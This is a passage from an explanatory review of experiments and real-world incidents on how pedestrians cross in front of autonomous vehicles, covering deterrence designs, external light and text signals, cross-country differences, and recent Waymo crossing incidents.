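The police officer had the clearest social effect, although he caught people in only half of his trials and crossing was not illegal in the game. Anyone he caught scored nothing for that delivery, so he threatened participants' earnings as well as representing the law. The other pedestrian's influence is harder to interpret because he stopped the traffic himself, and participants could walk across behind him. The waiting mother and child made no difference overall. Most participants said they would follow the rules in front of children in real life, but a cartoon child probably doesn't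 make people feel much shame.

Since the researchers told everyone that AVs always stop, the experiment shows what people do when they believe this, not how quickly they would come to believe it on a real street. A virtual crash also has little consequence, even though participants were falsely told that dying would end the game and make them lose their bonus. Social control seems able to reduce jaywalking in front of AVs, but in this experiment only a police officer had that effect, and few streets have an officer present.

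### Vehicles that sometimes refuse

Another response is to program AVs so that stepping out is sometimes worse than waiting. With the payoffs above, deterring pedestrians by hitting them would mean running down more than one in every 500 people who stepped out, which nobody would accept. Şahin and colleagues describe a proposal to use a milder, more frequent penalty, such as an AV that comes uncomfortably close without a serious risk of a crash. A fright as bad as ten short waits would deter pedestrians if it happened more than one time in five. But frightening people on purpose has its own problems, and a car that comes close enough to frighten someone has less room for error.

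Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2023) tested a gentler version in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*. Fifty people in Clemson, South Carolina, wore headsets and walked across a virtual four-lane road to collect food from a restaurant. In the scenario, the nearest crosswalk was too far away to use. The AVs travelled at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and reacted to each participant's position and speed.

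An AV kept going when it detected someone at the kerb facing the road. It slowed only if the person walked into its "conflict box", a strip as wide as the vehicle along its path, so someone who hesitated at the edge of the lane had to let it pass. In some trials the AVs showed a yellow light to indicate that they were negotiating, and a red one if they could no longer stop in time. In others they behaved the same way but showed no light. A third set added platoons of AVs with blue lights, which did not stop at all, followed by a few with yellow lights. Participants learned what the colours meant beforehand and had to show that they understood.

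The road also varied. It had either no divider, a central lane for left-turning vehicles, or a raised median where pedestrians could wait.

| Change | Wait at the kerb | Wait in the middle | Total crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light instead of no light | −1.8 s | −1.6 s | −3.3 s |
| Blue platoons added to yellow AVs | +2.1 s | +1.9 s | +3.8 s |
| Median instead of undivided road | −1.2 s | +5.9 s | +4.0 s |
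| Turn lane instead of undivided road | −0.8 s | +4.7 s | +3.5 s |

*Differences in average times from Zou and colleagues. Total time includes walking.*

The AVs drove by the same rule with and without the yellow light, so the difference in people's behavior can be attributed to the light. People set off sooner when it was on, even though it meant only that the AV would negotiate, presumably because they took it as a sign that the AV had detected them. This helps pedestrians, but it also removes one of the doubts that would otherwise keep them from exploiting a cautious AV. A company that wants its cars to keep moving may therefore have a reason not to show pedestrians that they have been detected.

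The blue light's effect is less clear. Adding blue platoons changed the AVs' behaviour as well as their lights, so people may have waited longer only because more cars did not stop. To isolate the light's effect, Zou and colleagues would have needed platoons that behaved the same way but had no blue light.

A real blue light would also probably stop deterring pedestrians once a few discovered that the AV would brake for them. A simulated AV can refuse to stop, but a real one has to brake for a person in its path if it can, whoever has priority. The yellow AVs have the same weakness in a milder form, since anyone bold enough to walk into the conflict box gets to go first. In an 11-foot (3.4-metre) lane, the box begins less than a metre from the edge of the lane if the car is of ordinary width and keeps to the middle. The rule does stop AVs from braking for everyone who only stands at the kerb,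 but it leaves timid pedestrians waiting longest.

Encountering AVs that didn't yield doesn't appear to have made participants dislike AVs. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2024) surveyed participants before and after the experiment and found that their attitudes to AVs and their trust in the systems had improved. The study had no comparison group whose AVs always yielded, so the improvement may come from familiarity, or from spending an hour around the cars without being harmed.

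The median made the whole crossing four seconds slower, but this probably isn't a disadvantage. People left the kerb sooner because they had to deal with only half the road, then waited in a protected place before crossing the other half. On the undivided road they had nowhere to stop, so they waited longer at the kerb and then crossed in one go. People waited in the middle almost as much with a turn lane as with a median, which is more worrying because vehicles can drive into a turn lane.

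### A line of trucks

A platoon of automated trucks has more reason than most vehicles not to yield. If the leading truck stops, every truck behind it must stop too, and repeated braking by heavily loaded trucks creates dangers. In *Wait or cross?*, 603 people in China imagined crossing a single-lane unmarked road in front of nine such trucks. They watched a first-person video in which the trucks passed at 20 km/h with gaps that widened from two seconds to nine, and pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross.

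On average, people let about five gaps pass before accepting one, and the gap they accepted was 5.35 seconds long. Only 10% accepted a gap of three seconds or less. Those averages may be too high for ordinary traffic, because each gap was longer than the one before, which gave anyone who noticed a reason to wait.

The trucks never slowed down, so the study can't show whether people would try to force a platoon to stop. It does partly support one step in Millard-Ball's argument. Participants who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk was the main influence on the gap they accepted. If trust in AVs grows, people may accept shorter gaps even when they don't intend to make the vehicle yield.

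### A zebra made of light

In shared space, even custom doesn't clearly favour the vehicle. *Wait or cross?* describes an experiment by Woodman and colleagues (2019) in which 28 people faced platoons of four AVs travelling at 1 to 16 km/h. People were more likely to accept short gaps in a shared space without markings or pavements than on a single-lane road with a pavement, even though they felt less safe in the shared space. The sample is small, but one would expect people who feel less safe to be more careful. Perhaps the participants felt entitled to cross in the shared space despite the risk they perceived.

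An AV might reduce that uncertainty by supplying the missing marking itself. *Effect of eHMI on pedestrian road crossing behavior in shared space* (Feng, Farah and van Arem, 2023) tested this in a virtual copy of the Marineterrein, a low-speed district of Amsterdam with no clear right of way. There, 54 participants met an AV three times: once without an eHMI, once with a green pedestrian sign on its windscreen, and once with a green zebra crossing that it projected onto the road. The researchers explained both signals beforehand and asked participants to cross at the last moment they felt safe.

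Neither signal significantly changed when people started to cross or how fast they walked. They set off after an average of 1.3 seconds with no signal, 1.3 with the sign and 1.5 with the projected zebra.

The signals came on too late to influence the decision to cross, so these results are not evidence that projected crossings don't work. The AV started 30 metres away at 15 km/h, slowed to 10 km/h from a distance of 15 metres, and displayed its signal at 5.6 metres. At those speeds the signal appeared about seven seconds after the start, when nearly everyone had left the kerb. In each condition, between 17 and 28 participants had set off before they looked at the AV. A fair test would project the stripes while people were still deciding whether to cross.

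Participants spent less time looking at the AV when it had either signal. Since the signals appeared so late, people were probably already in the road when they looked away. This was harmless here because the AV always stopped, but it would be riskier if a bicycle were overtaking the AV or if the AV had projected its stripes for someone else.

In a second Delft experiment, *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two real participants stood four metres apart in the same virtual space. The signals came on when the AV was 5.6 metres from the nearer person. The presence of a second pedestrian changed how people moved as they crossed. Where the two stood also affected how long the person farther from the AV waited and how she looked at it. A painted zebra is for anyone who reaches it, but a person standing four metres beyond a projected one has to guess whether the AV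 has detected her too.

A vehicle can give up its own priority and show this vividly by projecting stripes onto the road, but the projection doesn't oblige other drivers to yield as a painted crossing does. Traffic codes tie that duty to a fixed crossing, so a driver in the next lane could fairly object that there wasn't one, and might not have seen the stripes at all in bright sunlight. The pedestrian may still expect everyone to yield, because the stripes look like a zebra crossing. ISO advises that vehicles should describe their own behaviour and not instruct pedestrians, which seems especially sound here because stripes across a road are very close to an instruction to cross.

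### Why a signal counts for more without a crossing

The cyan light band in Leeds made a detectable difference only where there was no zebra, partly because a signal has less room to raise the probability of crossing when that probability is already high. If a signal adds 1 to the log-odds of crossing, it raises an undecided pedestrian's probability of crossing from 50% to 73%. If a zebra and a slowing car have already brought the probability to 95%, the same signal raises it only to 98%. A signal can therefore appear to work only at a plain kerb even if people pay it equal attention at a zebra.

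People may also rely on signals more when they are unsure. In *Pedestrians' intent to cross in a fully autonomous vehicle environment* (2024), 60 people watched 10 to 12 AVs pass on a one-lane road and pressed a button when they intended to cross. The AVs displayed "Cross!" or "Stop!", and the gaps between them were safe, risky or unsafe. Participants followed "Cross!" more readily when the gap was uncertain or they had waited a long time.

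The message did not always match the gap, and 18% of all decisions to cross came at unsafe gaps. Overall, 69% came when the display read "Cross!". Pressing a button is easier than stepping into a road, so these percentages exaggerate the danger. But they suggest that a signal influences pedestrians most when they are least able to check it, which is also when a wrong or misdirected signal would do the most harm.

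### One lane stops and the other does not

On a road with several lanes, an accurate signal can still mislead pedestrians. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tracked the eyes of 45 people aged 20 to 28 as they crossed a virtual four-lane street without traffic lights. AVs approached in two lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and in each trial only the AVs in one lane yielded. Some AVs displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what the vehicle was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some displayed nothing.

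When only the nearer lane had displays, the average wait fell from 11.7 seconds without displays to 8.9 with descriptions and 7.6 with advice. When both lanes had them, the wait rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, which suggests that people needed extra time to sort out two sets of messages.

Ye and colleagues counted a participant as misled if she looked only briefly at the AVs that were not going to yield and waited only briefly before crossing their lane. They based the cut-offs on trials in which the yielding AVs had no display. The table gives the results for trials in which the nearer AVs kept going and the farther ones yielded.

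| Display on the nearer AVs, which do not stop | Misled when the farther AVs display "Walk" | Misled when the farther AVs display "Braking" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 11% |
| "Stop" | 47% | 11% |
| "Driving" | 9% | 7% |

"Walk" was accurate for the yielding AV, but about half of the participants seem to have applied it to the whole road. "Braking" caused much less trouble, probably because it clearly refers to one vehicle. Oddly, "Stop" on the nearer AVs barely helped, while "Driving" did help. When two orders contradict each other, people may follow whichever they prefer, whereas "Driving" describes what the car about to reach them is doing.

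When the nearer AVs yielded and the farther ones did not, the result depended on whether the farther AVs had a display. "Walk" again misled more people than "Braking" if they had none (42% against 16%), but if they had one, "Walk" misled only 4% and "Braking" about 30%. Ye and colleagues' results therefore don't support a rule that descriptions are always safer than advice.

Being misled in this sense means looking and waiting too little, which isn't the same as being hit. But participants misled by the farther AVs had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the nearer lane. Ye and colleagues define a serious conflict as less than 1.5 seconds between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car reaching that point. Most participants worked in transport or studied it, so they might be expected to do better than the general public.

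On real streets, the most important condition for the next few years is the one in which the nearer vehicle has no display and doesn't stop, because that describes an ordinary car. An AV in the far lane that displays "Walk", or projects a zebra across the road, is also signaling the pedestrian to cross the nearer lane, which it doesn't control. It would be safer for the AV to show only that it is stopping and to keep any projected stripes within its own lane. The pedestrian would then have to treat each lane as a separate crossing, as is necessary on an unmarked road.

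## How the country changes what a crossing means

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in a single country, many of them in Leeds or Delft. Someone who learned to cross the road in Shanghai or Tokyo may expect something different from a car approaching an identical crossing. Several research groups have therefore run the same experiment in two or three countries. They usually find differences and often attribute them to culture, but few concern crossings, and most concern how cautious people are on any road or how they understand a signal on the vehicle.

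### Three scenes in three countries

In the most direct test, from 2019, researchers used BMW's virtual-reality pedestrian simulator in test studios in Mountain View, Mannheim and Shanghai. The 82 participants, about 30 each in the US and Germany and just over 20 in China, stood at the side of a virtual road while an AV approached from the left at 25 mph (40 km/h). They pressed a button once they thought they knew what it would do. The picture then froze, and they said whether the AV was going to give way or pass, and how certain they were. They didn't have to cross, because the study tested whether they could recognize the AV's intention.

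| Scene | Who has priority, according to the researchers | What the AV did |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing on a two-lane street | The pedestrian | Always gave way |
| The same street, away from the zebra | The AV | Gave way or passed |
| Car park without lane markings | Undefined | Gave way or passed |

In the American version, a crossing guard also stood at the zebra, ready to stop the car.

The AV had either no signal, an icon behind the windscreen, or a white light band that pulsed slowly when the AV was giving way and rapidly when it was going to pass. Each participant saw every combination once, which made 15 trials. The signals came on when the AV was 40 metres away. If it was giving way, it started braking at 20 metres, when it was 1.8 seconds from the pedestrian at its current speed. In trials without a signal, anyone who answered before that point had only the scene to go by, so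 one would expect stripes to matter a good deal.

Right-of-way cues had surprisingly little effect. In the US and Germany, a few overall tests suggested that priority had some effect, but no two scenes differed reliably after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Chinese participants recognised a passing automated vehicle more often in the car park than on the plain street, by 14 percentage points, but that comparison did not involve the zebra crossing.

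When the AV gave way without a signal, participants in China understood it best at the zebra crossing and worst in the car park. With either the light band or the icon, their accuracy was fairly stable across the three scenes. In the US, the light band improved recognition in all three scenes, while the icon improved it only at the zebra crossing, where the crossing guard stood.

The researchers suggest that local stopping habits might explain the Chinese results. They cite earlier work that found few drivers in China stop for pedestrians. Pedestrians used to this may not expect any car to yield, whether a person or a program is driving, and may pay little attention to a signal that it will. The researchers see some support for this in the car park, where the signals did help. They conclude that matching distances, speeds and priority rules is not enough to make a scene comparable across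 countries, because people also bring expectations about what normally happens in such a place.

That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment can't show that stopping habits caused the difference. Low stopping rates would lead Chinese participants to doubt a yielding car everywhere, including at the zebra. To explain why they did better at the zebra than in the car park, one must also assume that they expect drivers to stop more often at a zebra, but Germans and Americans presumably expect that too.

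The statistics are also weak. The researchers analysed each country separately, and a significant result in Shanghai alongside a non-significant one in Mannheim doesn't show that the two cities differ. Showing that would take a single analysis with country as a factor. In China, each percentage for one scene and one signal comes from about 22 answers, so its margin of error can be as large as 20 percentage points either way. The researchers ran 18 tests of whether the effect of the signals depended on the scene, covering three countries, two intentions and three measures. Three were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance alone. The Chinese result, with a p-value of 0.041, was the weakest of the three.

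The study's design also makes the effect of the zebra hard to interpret. The researchers never showed an AV driving past someone at the zebra, because that would have broken the traffic code. They also grouped the trials by scene, so participants could have noticed that the AV always gave way at the zebra, though they had only three trials to do so. In the US, the zebra was paired with a crossing guard, so the study can't separate the effect of the stripes from that of the guard.

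### Japanese caution, with and without a zebra

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison. It analysed trials in which 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo wore headsets and walked across a virtual two-way street. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. Each person crossed 15 times alone with no marked crossing, 15 times with a zebra crossing nearby that they could use or ignore, and 30 times with virtual pedestrians. The cars stopped only at the zebra crossing, and only if the participant was close to it. The paper does not describe the cars as automated.

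Japanese participants were more cautious than German participants. When people crossed alone without a zebra crossing, the median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both countries, but a quarter of the German crossings used gaps of 4.5 seconds or less, compared with 5.5 seconds or less in Japan. Japanese participants also walked slightly faster, at 1.48 metres per second against 1.43, so they could have managed with shorter gaps.

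For the meaning of a crossing, what matters is whether the zebra changed behaviour more in one country than in the other.

| Median | Germany | Japan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait with no zebra | 9.5 s | 12.7 s | 3.2 s |
| Wait with a zebra nearby | 7.3 s | 10.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Gap accepted by people who ignored the zebra | 5.5 s | 6.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Gap accepted by people who used the zebra | 4.5 s | 5.5 s | 1.0 s |

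Zebra crossings apparently had a similar effect in both countries. In each, the median wait was about two seconds shorter with a zebra, and people who used the zebra accepted gaps about a second shorter than people who ignored it. The Japanese were more cautious by roughly the same amount in every row, so the countries seem to differ in general caution rather than in what a zebra means to pedestrians.

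That finding does not fit well with the idea that pedestrians learn to rely less on crosswalk markings where drivers ignore them. Fewer than one in four Japanese drivers stopped at crosswalks in 2020, so we would expect a zebra crossing to reassure people less in Tokyo than in Saarbrücken. But the simulated cars stopped reliably, and seeing this over 15 trials may have outweighed what participants had learned in real traffic. The accepted gaps are also hard to compare because participants chose whether to use the zebra crossing, and someone who sees a long gap has less reason to walk over to the crossing. The medians are also coarse, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the effect of the zebra crossing differed between the countries.

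They instead tested whether a model trained on data from one country could predict behaviour in the other. The model, a neural network, predicted whether a pedestrian would use the zebra crossing. It used information from each trial up to the moment the pedestrian entered the road, such as waiting time, walking speed and which gaps in traffic the pedestrian had refused.

| Training data | Correct for German participants | Correct for Japanese participants |
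|---|---|---|
| Same country | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Other country | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Both countries | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Both countries, with the country as an extra input | 93.9% | 94.3% |

*Results for participants whose other trials the model had not seen.*

A model trained on one country's data performed two or three percentage points worse on the other's. Training on data from both countries more than made up for that loss, but adding each trial's country as an input made performance slightly worse. Predictions of accepted gaps also transferred well, with an average error of about 1.1 seconds in either direction.

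The results suggest that hesitant people are more common in Tokyo than in Saarbrücken, but that equally hesitant people in the two cities make much the same choices. How long someone has waited is already a measure of their caution, so adding nationality to a model that includes waiting time may improve its predictions very little.

Predictions of people's paths transferred less well. For Japanese participants who ignored the zebra and walked straight across, a network trained in Germany was wrong by an average of 1.4 metres, compared with 0.7 metres for one trained in Japan. The Germans seem to have been less decided. About 4.6% of those who started outside the zebra moved onto it while crossing, and the rest tended to drift closer to it. Japanese participants had usually decided whether to use it before leaving the kerb. This is the clearest difference in how people used the crossing itself,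 and it matters because an AV has to predict where a person in the road will be a second later. But a difference in where people walk doesn't show that they disagree about who should go first.

### Following other people across

Pedestrians also take cues from each other, and how strongly they do so seems to vary between countries. In the 30 trials with virtual pedestrians, one of them led by crossing in a gap of either 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the leader took the riskier 4-second gap, the median gap German participants accepted fell from 6.5 seconds to 5.5. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5 seconds, although the riskiest quarter of Japanese crossings shifted towards shorter gaps.

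Observations on real streets show the same pattern. Pelé and colleagues (2017) filmed pedestrians at traffic lights in Nagoya and Strasbourg. The Japanese were about half as likely as the French to be influenced by others when crossing on red, according to *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024). A red light means pedestrians do not have priority, so this result is about obeying a rule as well as copying other people.

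Martín Serrano and colleagues then studied how companions affect people's decisions to cross in front of an AV at a crosswalk. Fifteen people in Alcalá de Henares, near Madrid, and 15 in Sydney wore headsets and stood with their backs to a virtual street. They turned round when the AV was 30 metres away and crossed when they thought it was safe. The AV stopped gently from 18 km/h, stopped hard from 30 km/h, or braked too softly from 30 km/h and came to rest beyond the crosswalk. In the main trials, four virtual pedestrians also crossed, setting off after the AV had stopped, near the end of its braking, or before it had begun to brake.

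The researchers measured how far away the AV was when the participant entered its lane. A greater distance means the participant committed to crossing earlier, before the AV had shown that it would stop. Spanish participants entered earlier than Australian participants in six of the nine combinations, at the 90% confidence level. Daring companions led the Spanish participants to step out sooner even when the AV did not yield, but affected the Australians this way only when the AV was stopping gently.

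Although the Australians were slower to step out, they tended to rate the hard stop as safer than the Spaniards did. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that this is because the Australians intended to cross only once it was clear that the AV would stop, so late braking mattered less to them.

Every trial took place at a crosswalk, so the experiment can't show whether the crosswalk meant something different in the two countries. The Australians might have been just as careful on an unmarked road. Fifteen people from each country is also a small sample for drawing conclusions about Spaniards and Australians. The groups also used different headsets, a Meta Quest 2 for the Spanish group and an HTC Vive for the Australian group, and a headset can affect how far away a car seems.

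Nine of the 15 Sydney participants were of Asian origin, and Martín Serrano and colleagues take their findings as support for the view that pedestrians of Asian origin are more cautious than those of European origin. The findings can't support that conclusion, because the nine all lived in Sydney, wore a different headset from the comparison group and were counted in the results only as Australians. Comparing them with the other six Sydney participants would have held the city and equipment constant, though the numbers would still have been tiny.

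### How people understand signals on the vehicle

Most cross-country research on AVs concerns eHMIs, where national differences are easier to find. In the BMW simulator experiment, the light band raised correct recognition of a yielding AV from 59% to 87% in the US and from 64% to 86% in Germany. In China neither signal reliably improved recognition, although people answered faster with one. Some Chinese participants took the slow pulsing for a warning, and others thought it was decoration. The difference lies in how people understood this particular light, which was designed in Germany, and it would probably have arisen on any kind of road.

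In Germany, the light band improved accuracy when the AV was going to yield, but reduced it from 97% to 83% when the AV was not. If both intentions count equally, overall accuracy rose only from 80.5% to 84.5%. Without a signal, Germans tended to assume that the car would pass, which is the safer mistake. The light seems mainly to have made them more likely to answer that the car would yield, even when the light pulsed rapidly to signal that it would not.

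Some signals seem to work in more than one country. Joisten, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Automated Vehicles and Pedestrian Groups*, showed online videos to 126 German and 79 Chinese participants. In both countries, a "walking person" symbol affected willingness to cross and trust more consistently than a smiling face did. This is probably because a walking figure already appears on traffic lights and signs, whereas a smile on a car could mean several things.

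In *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Wesseling (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two kinds of signal in virtual reality. One kind drew on traffic signs and road markings that people had already learned, and the other on associations that might be innate. People in both cultures tested found the learned symbols more intuitive. Pedestrians preferred symbols based on traffic signs, while drivers preferred those based on road markings, which is weak evidence against projecting a zebra crossing onto the road for pedestrians. In a separate online survey, people in China, Germany and the US all rated displays highly. Chinese participants were keener than the others on augmented reality and on assistants in wearable devices.

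Wesseling recommends the same hardware everywhere, with software that adapts the message to the country. This could work well for wording and symbols, but people who learned a symbol from local traffic may also have learned how far to rely on it. A picture of a zebra crossing could be clear in two countries and still reassure pedestrians more in the one where drivers usually stop.

The tone of a vehicle's message may matter as well as its content. Lanzer and colleagues (2020) showed online videos of an automated delivery vehicle, either at a crosswalk or on the street, to 34 German and 56 Chinese participants. The vehicle's messages to pedestrians ranged from polite to dominant. *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) reports that politeness made the Chinese participants more likely to comply and raised trust and acceptance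 in both countries. Its summary does not separate the crosswalk from the street, so it doesn't show whether politeness worked equally well in both places. The difference should matter, because a vehicle that asks a pedestrian to wait at a crosswalk is asking her to give up her priority, while on the street it may only be asking for its own.

Colley and colleagues compared Germans and Americans because they considered the two countries' traffic cultures similar. They reasoned that if differences appeared even there, differences between less similar countries would be larger. Thirteen Germans and 15 Americans crossed a virtual street on a computer, using a mouse and keyboard, six times over three days within a week. In half of the crossings, the AVs had a cyan light bar that pulsed when they were going to yield. The researchers did not vary the crossing.

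The light bar raised both groups' trust in and understanding of the AVs. Both groups also gave similar reasons for their decisions. Distance made up about 32% of the total weight among the Germans and 33% among the Americans, and the light bar about 19% in each group. Americans reported less mental effort with the light bar, whereas Germans at first reported more. The Americans also collided with vehicles more often, increasingly so over the three days. Colley and colleagues suggest that this was because the Americans entered the road earlier.

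That would make the Americans greater risk-takers, but the questionnaires suggest the reverse. On a six-point scale of how often they deliberately broke rules as pedestrians, the Germans averaged 3.25 and the Americans 2.33. Perhaps the Americans were less honest in their answers, or worse at steering with a keyboard. In a group of 15, a few people who found the controls awkward or stopped taking the task seriously could account for much of the difference. Collisions were more common with the light bar than without it in both countries, so its main drawback does not seem to be specific to one of them.

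### What "culture" could stand for

A difference between people in two countries could come from traffic law, driver behaviour, street design, attitudes to machines or how participants were chosen. Calling it "culture" doesn't show which of these an AV company would have to take into account, and some of them can change within a few years.

The law differed even where the experimenters tried to hold priority constant. In the BMW simulator, participants stood waiting at the zebra, which already gives a pedestrian priority in Germany but probably not in California or China. In China, the plain street was not purely an "AV priority" scene, because drivers there must give way to people who are crossing. Participants in the three countries therefore saw the same picture but faced different legal situations. Still, the zebra did not make the most difference in Mannheim, as it should have if the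 law had driven the answers.

Drivers' behaviour varies within countries as well as between them. For *From Ambiguous Intentions to Reassuring Yielding*, Wang and Huang (2026) collected more than 50,000 comments about yielding from four Chinese websites and analysed 1,229 of them closely. One commenter praised the way drivers yield in Hangzhou. Another had expected a car to yield at a small junction without lights in Beijing, but it didn't brake. Both cities share a national traffic law and the traditions people usually mean by Chinese culture, so those can't explain the contrast. Enforcement and local habit are more likely reasons, although two comments are only anecdotes.

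Wang and Huang interpret the comments through *li*, the Confucian idea of ritual and proper conduct. They sort what people expect of vehicles into "norm" (clear rules and predictable behaviour), "vitality" (a smooth rhythm, without rushing or dragging) and "modesty" (restraint and goodwill). On this view, an AV that stops safely but abruptly could still seem rude. That is plausible, but etiquette plays a modest role in their data. About 58% of the 1,223 coded passages fell under "norm", and only 65 (5%) were about yielding as a courtesy. They searched for comments on yielding and did not test whether a more courteous AV changes anyone's decision. They also had no other country for comparison, and people in Leeds or Chicago might complain about drivers in similar proportions.

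Drivers' behaviour can also change within a few years. The share of Japanese drivers who stopped at crosswalks more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. Results from Shanghai in 2019 may be out of date if drivers there have changed too. If pedestrians' expectations about crossings come mainly from watching drivers, researchers would have to measure those expectations every few years, separately in each city.

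Martín Serrano and colleagues used an identical virtual street in Spain, where people drive on the right, and Australia, where they drive on the left, so the traffic can have been on the familiar side for only one group. Participants had to turn round and find an AV that was already 30 metres away. Anyone who looked the wrong way first would have stepped out later, and the researchers would have counted this as caution. The same problem may affect Zhang and colleagues' results from Tokyo. When they explain how they calculated gaps, the car in the nearer lane comes from the left, as it would in Germany but not in Japan. If the Tokyo participants had the same street, unfamiliar traffic could account for part of their extra three seconds of waiting. Mirroring the street for one country would solve this, but the two versions would then differ slightly.

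Differences between the samples are a more familiar problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with participants from the same age range, obtained similar results, and concluded that the behaviour reflected culture rather than age or individual differences. Matching for age rules out age, but not the other differences between people who volunteer at a laboratory in Saarbrücken and those who volunteer in Tokyo. The way researchers run the test can also matter as much as the country they run it in. Colley and colleagues also tested 24 people in Germany with a headset, who waited on the pavement for an average of 10.8 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for the Germans who used a keyboard. This difference is larger than the one between Germany and Japan.

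Only one of these explanations, attitudes to automation, is specific to AVs. According to *Philosophy* (2025), a research announcement from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, the Japanese show more respect for robots and AI agents than Westerners do. If that respect extends to AVs on the street, pedestrians in Tokyo may be less inclined than those in San Francisco to step out in front of an AV just because it will stop, and Millard-Ball's game of chicken would be a bigger problem in some countries than in others. But the Japanese participants in the simulator waited longer for cars that nobody had described as automated. Respect for machines therefore can't be the main reason for their caution, though it might add to it when the car has no driver. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants in each country that a person was driving.

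Comparing two cities in one country might isolate the effect of drivers' behaviour better than comparing two countries. Hangzhou and a Chinese city where drivers seldom stop would have the same traffic code and signs, and traffic would drive on the same side of the road. Researchers could show people in both cities an AV approaching, with and without a zebra crossing, and ask them how many of the last ten drivers had stopped for them. If the zebra crossing made people in Hangzhou much more willing to cross but had little effect in the other city, local drivers' stopping habits would be the most likely explanation.

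## What happens at crossings where driverless cars already run

Pedestrians may learn how far to rely on a crossing by watching local traffic, which in several American and Chinese cities now includes driverless cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. They injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. It is much less clear how often they stop for people waiting at the kerb, because the published figures count crashes rather than stops.

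### How the car decides

A driverless car usually has a marked crosswalk on its map before its sensors can detect it. The company first drives around the city to record lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and crosswalks. Waymo started doing this in Denver in September 2025 with employees behind the wheel, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). On later trips, the car finds its position on the map and uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to check the map against the street.

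The same sensors detect people. The software tracks each person's position and movement, then predicts where they might be over the next few seconds. It uses these predictions and the priority rule for that place to determine whether the car should carry on, slow down or stop. It repeats this many times a second, so the car can still brake for someone the software first predicted would stay on the kerb.

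A crosswalk marking can affect both the software's prediction of whether a pedestrian will cross and the right-of-way rule it applies. People are more likely to step out at a crosswalk than elsewhere, so software that accounts for this will brake more readily there, but it may brake less readily elsewhere. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a human supervisor on board killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona away from any crosswalk. Federal investigators found that the software's design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

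A driverless car can track a pedestrian for only a limited time before the decision to stop has to be made. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of v²/(2d), so at a given speed, halving the distance doubles the braking required.

| Where a car at 30 km/h starts to brake | Time gap at that point | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m before the crossing | 4.8 s | 0.9 m/s² |
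| 20 m | 2.4 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.2 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.6 s | 6.9 m/s² |

The car can still stop when it is ten metres away, and by then its software has had more time to detect what the pedestrian is doing. But she has spent those seconds watching a car that showed no sign of yielding. If she reacts by standing still, the software may classify her as not intending to cross. A developer can avoid this standoff by making the car slow for anyone near the kerb, but then it will also slow for people waiting for a bus.

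### Stopping where there is no paint

An unmarked crosswalk is harder for a driverless car to identify because it has no stripes for a camera to detect. The car's map has to show that pedestrians may have priority there, and the human drivers behind the car may not know this.

This seems to have happened in Denver on 27 August 2026. An empty Waymo stopped on West 8th Avenue at Delaware Street, where there is no marked crosswalk or stop sign. The car behind it stopped too, but a third car hit that one and pushed it into the Waymo. Waymo told reporters that its vehicle had stopped for a pedestrian waiting in the curb cut, the ramp down to the road, and that the person then crossed safely. The two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one said they hadn't seen anyone crossing. Police cited the driver who caused the crash for following too closely. Nobody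 was seriously injured.

The two accounts could both be true. A driver two cars back can easily miss someone standing at the kerb, especially at a corner with no painted lines to remind drivers to look for pedestrians. Westword reports that Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at intersections even where there are no lines, so the Waymo followed the law by stopping, though local drivers may not expect cars to do so. The crash also shows that a car that has stopped for a pedestrian can still be pushed into her path if another vehicle hits it from behind.

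Such crashes appear to be uncommon. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in only six of those. In half of the 48, it was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped.

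### A fallen toddler and a hidden child

Predictions of a pedestrian's movement usually assume that she will keep walking. On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father. According to his account to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, summarised in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. The car seemed to have detected them and displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would. He believed that his daughter could easily have died.

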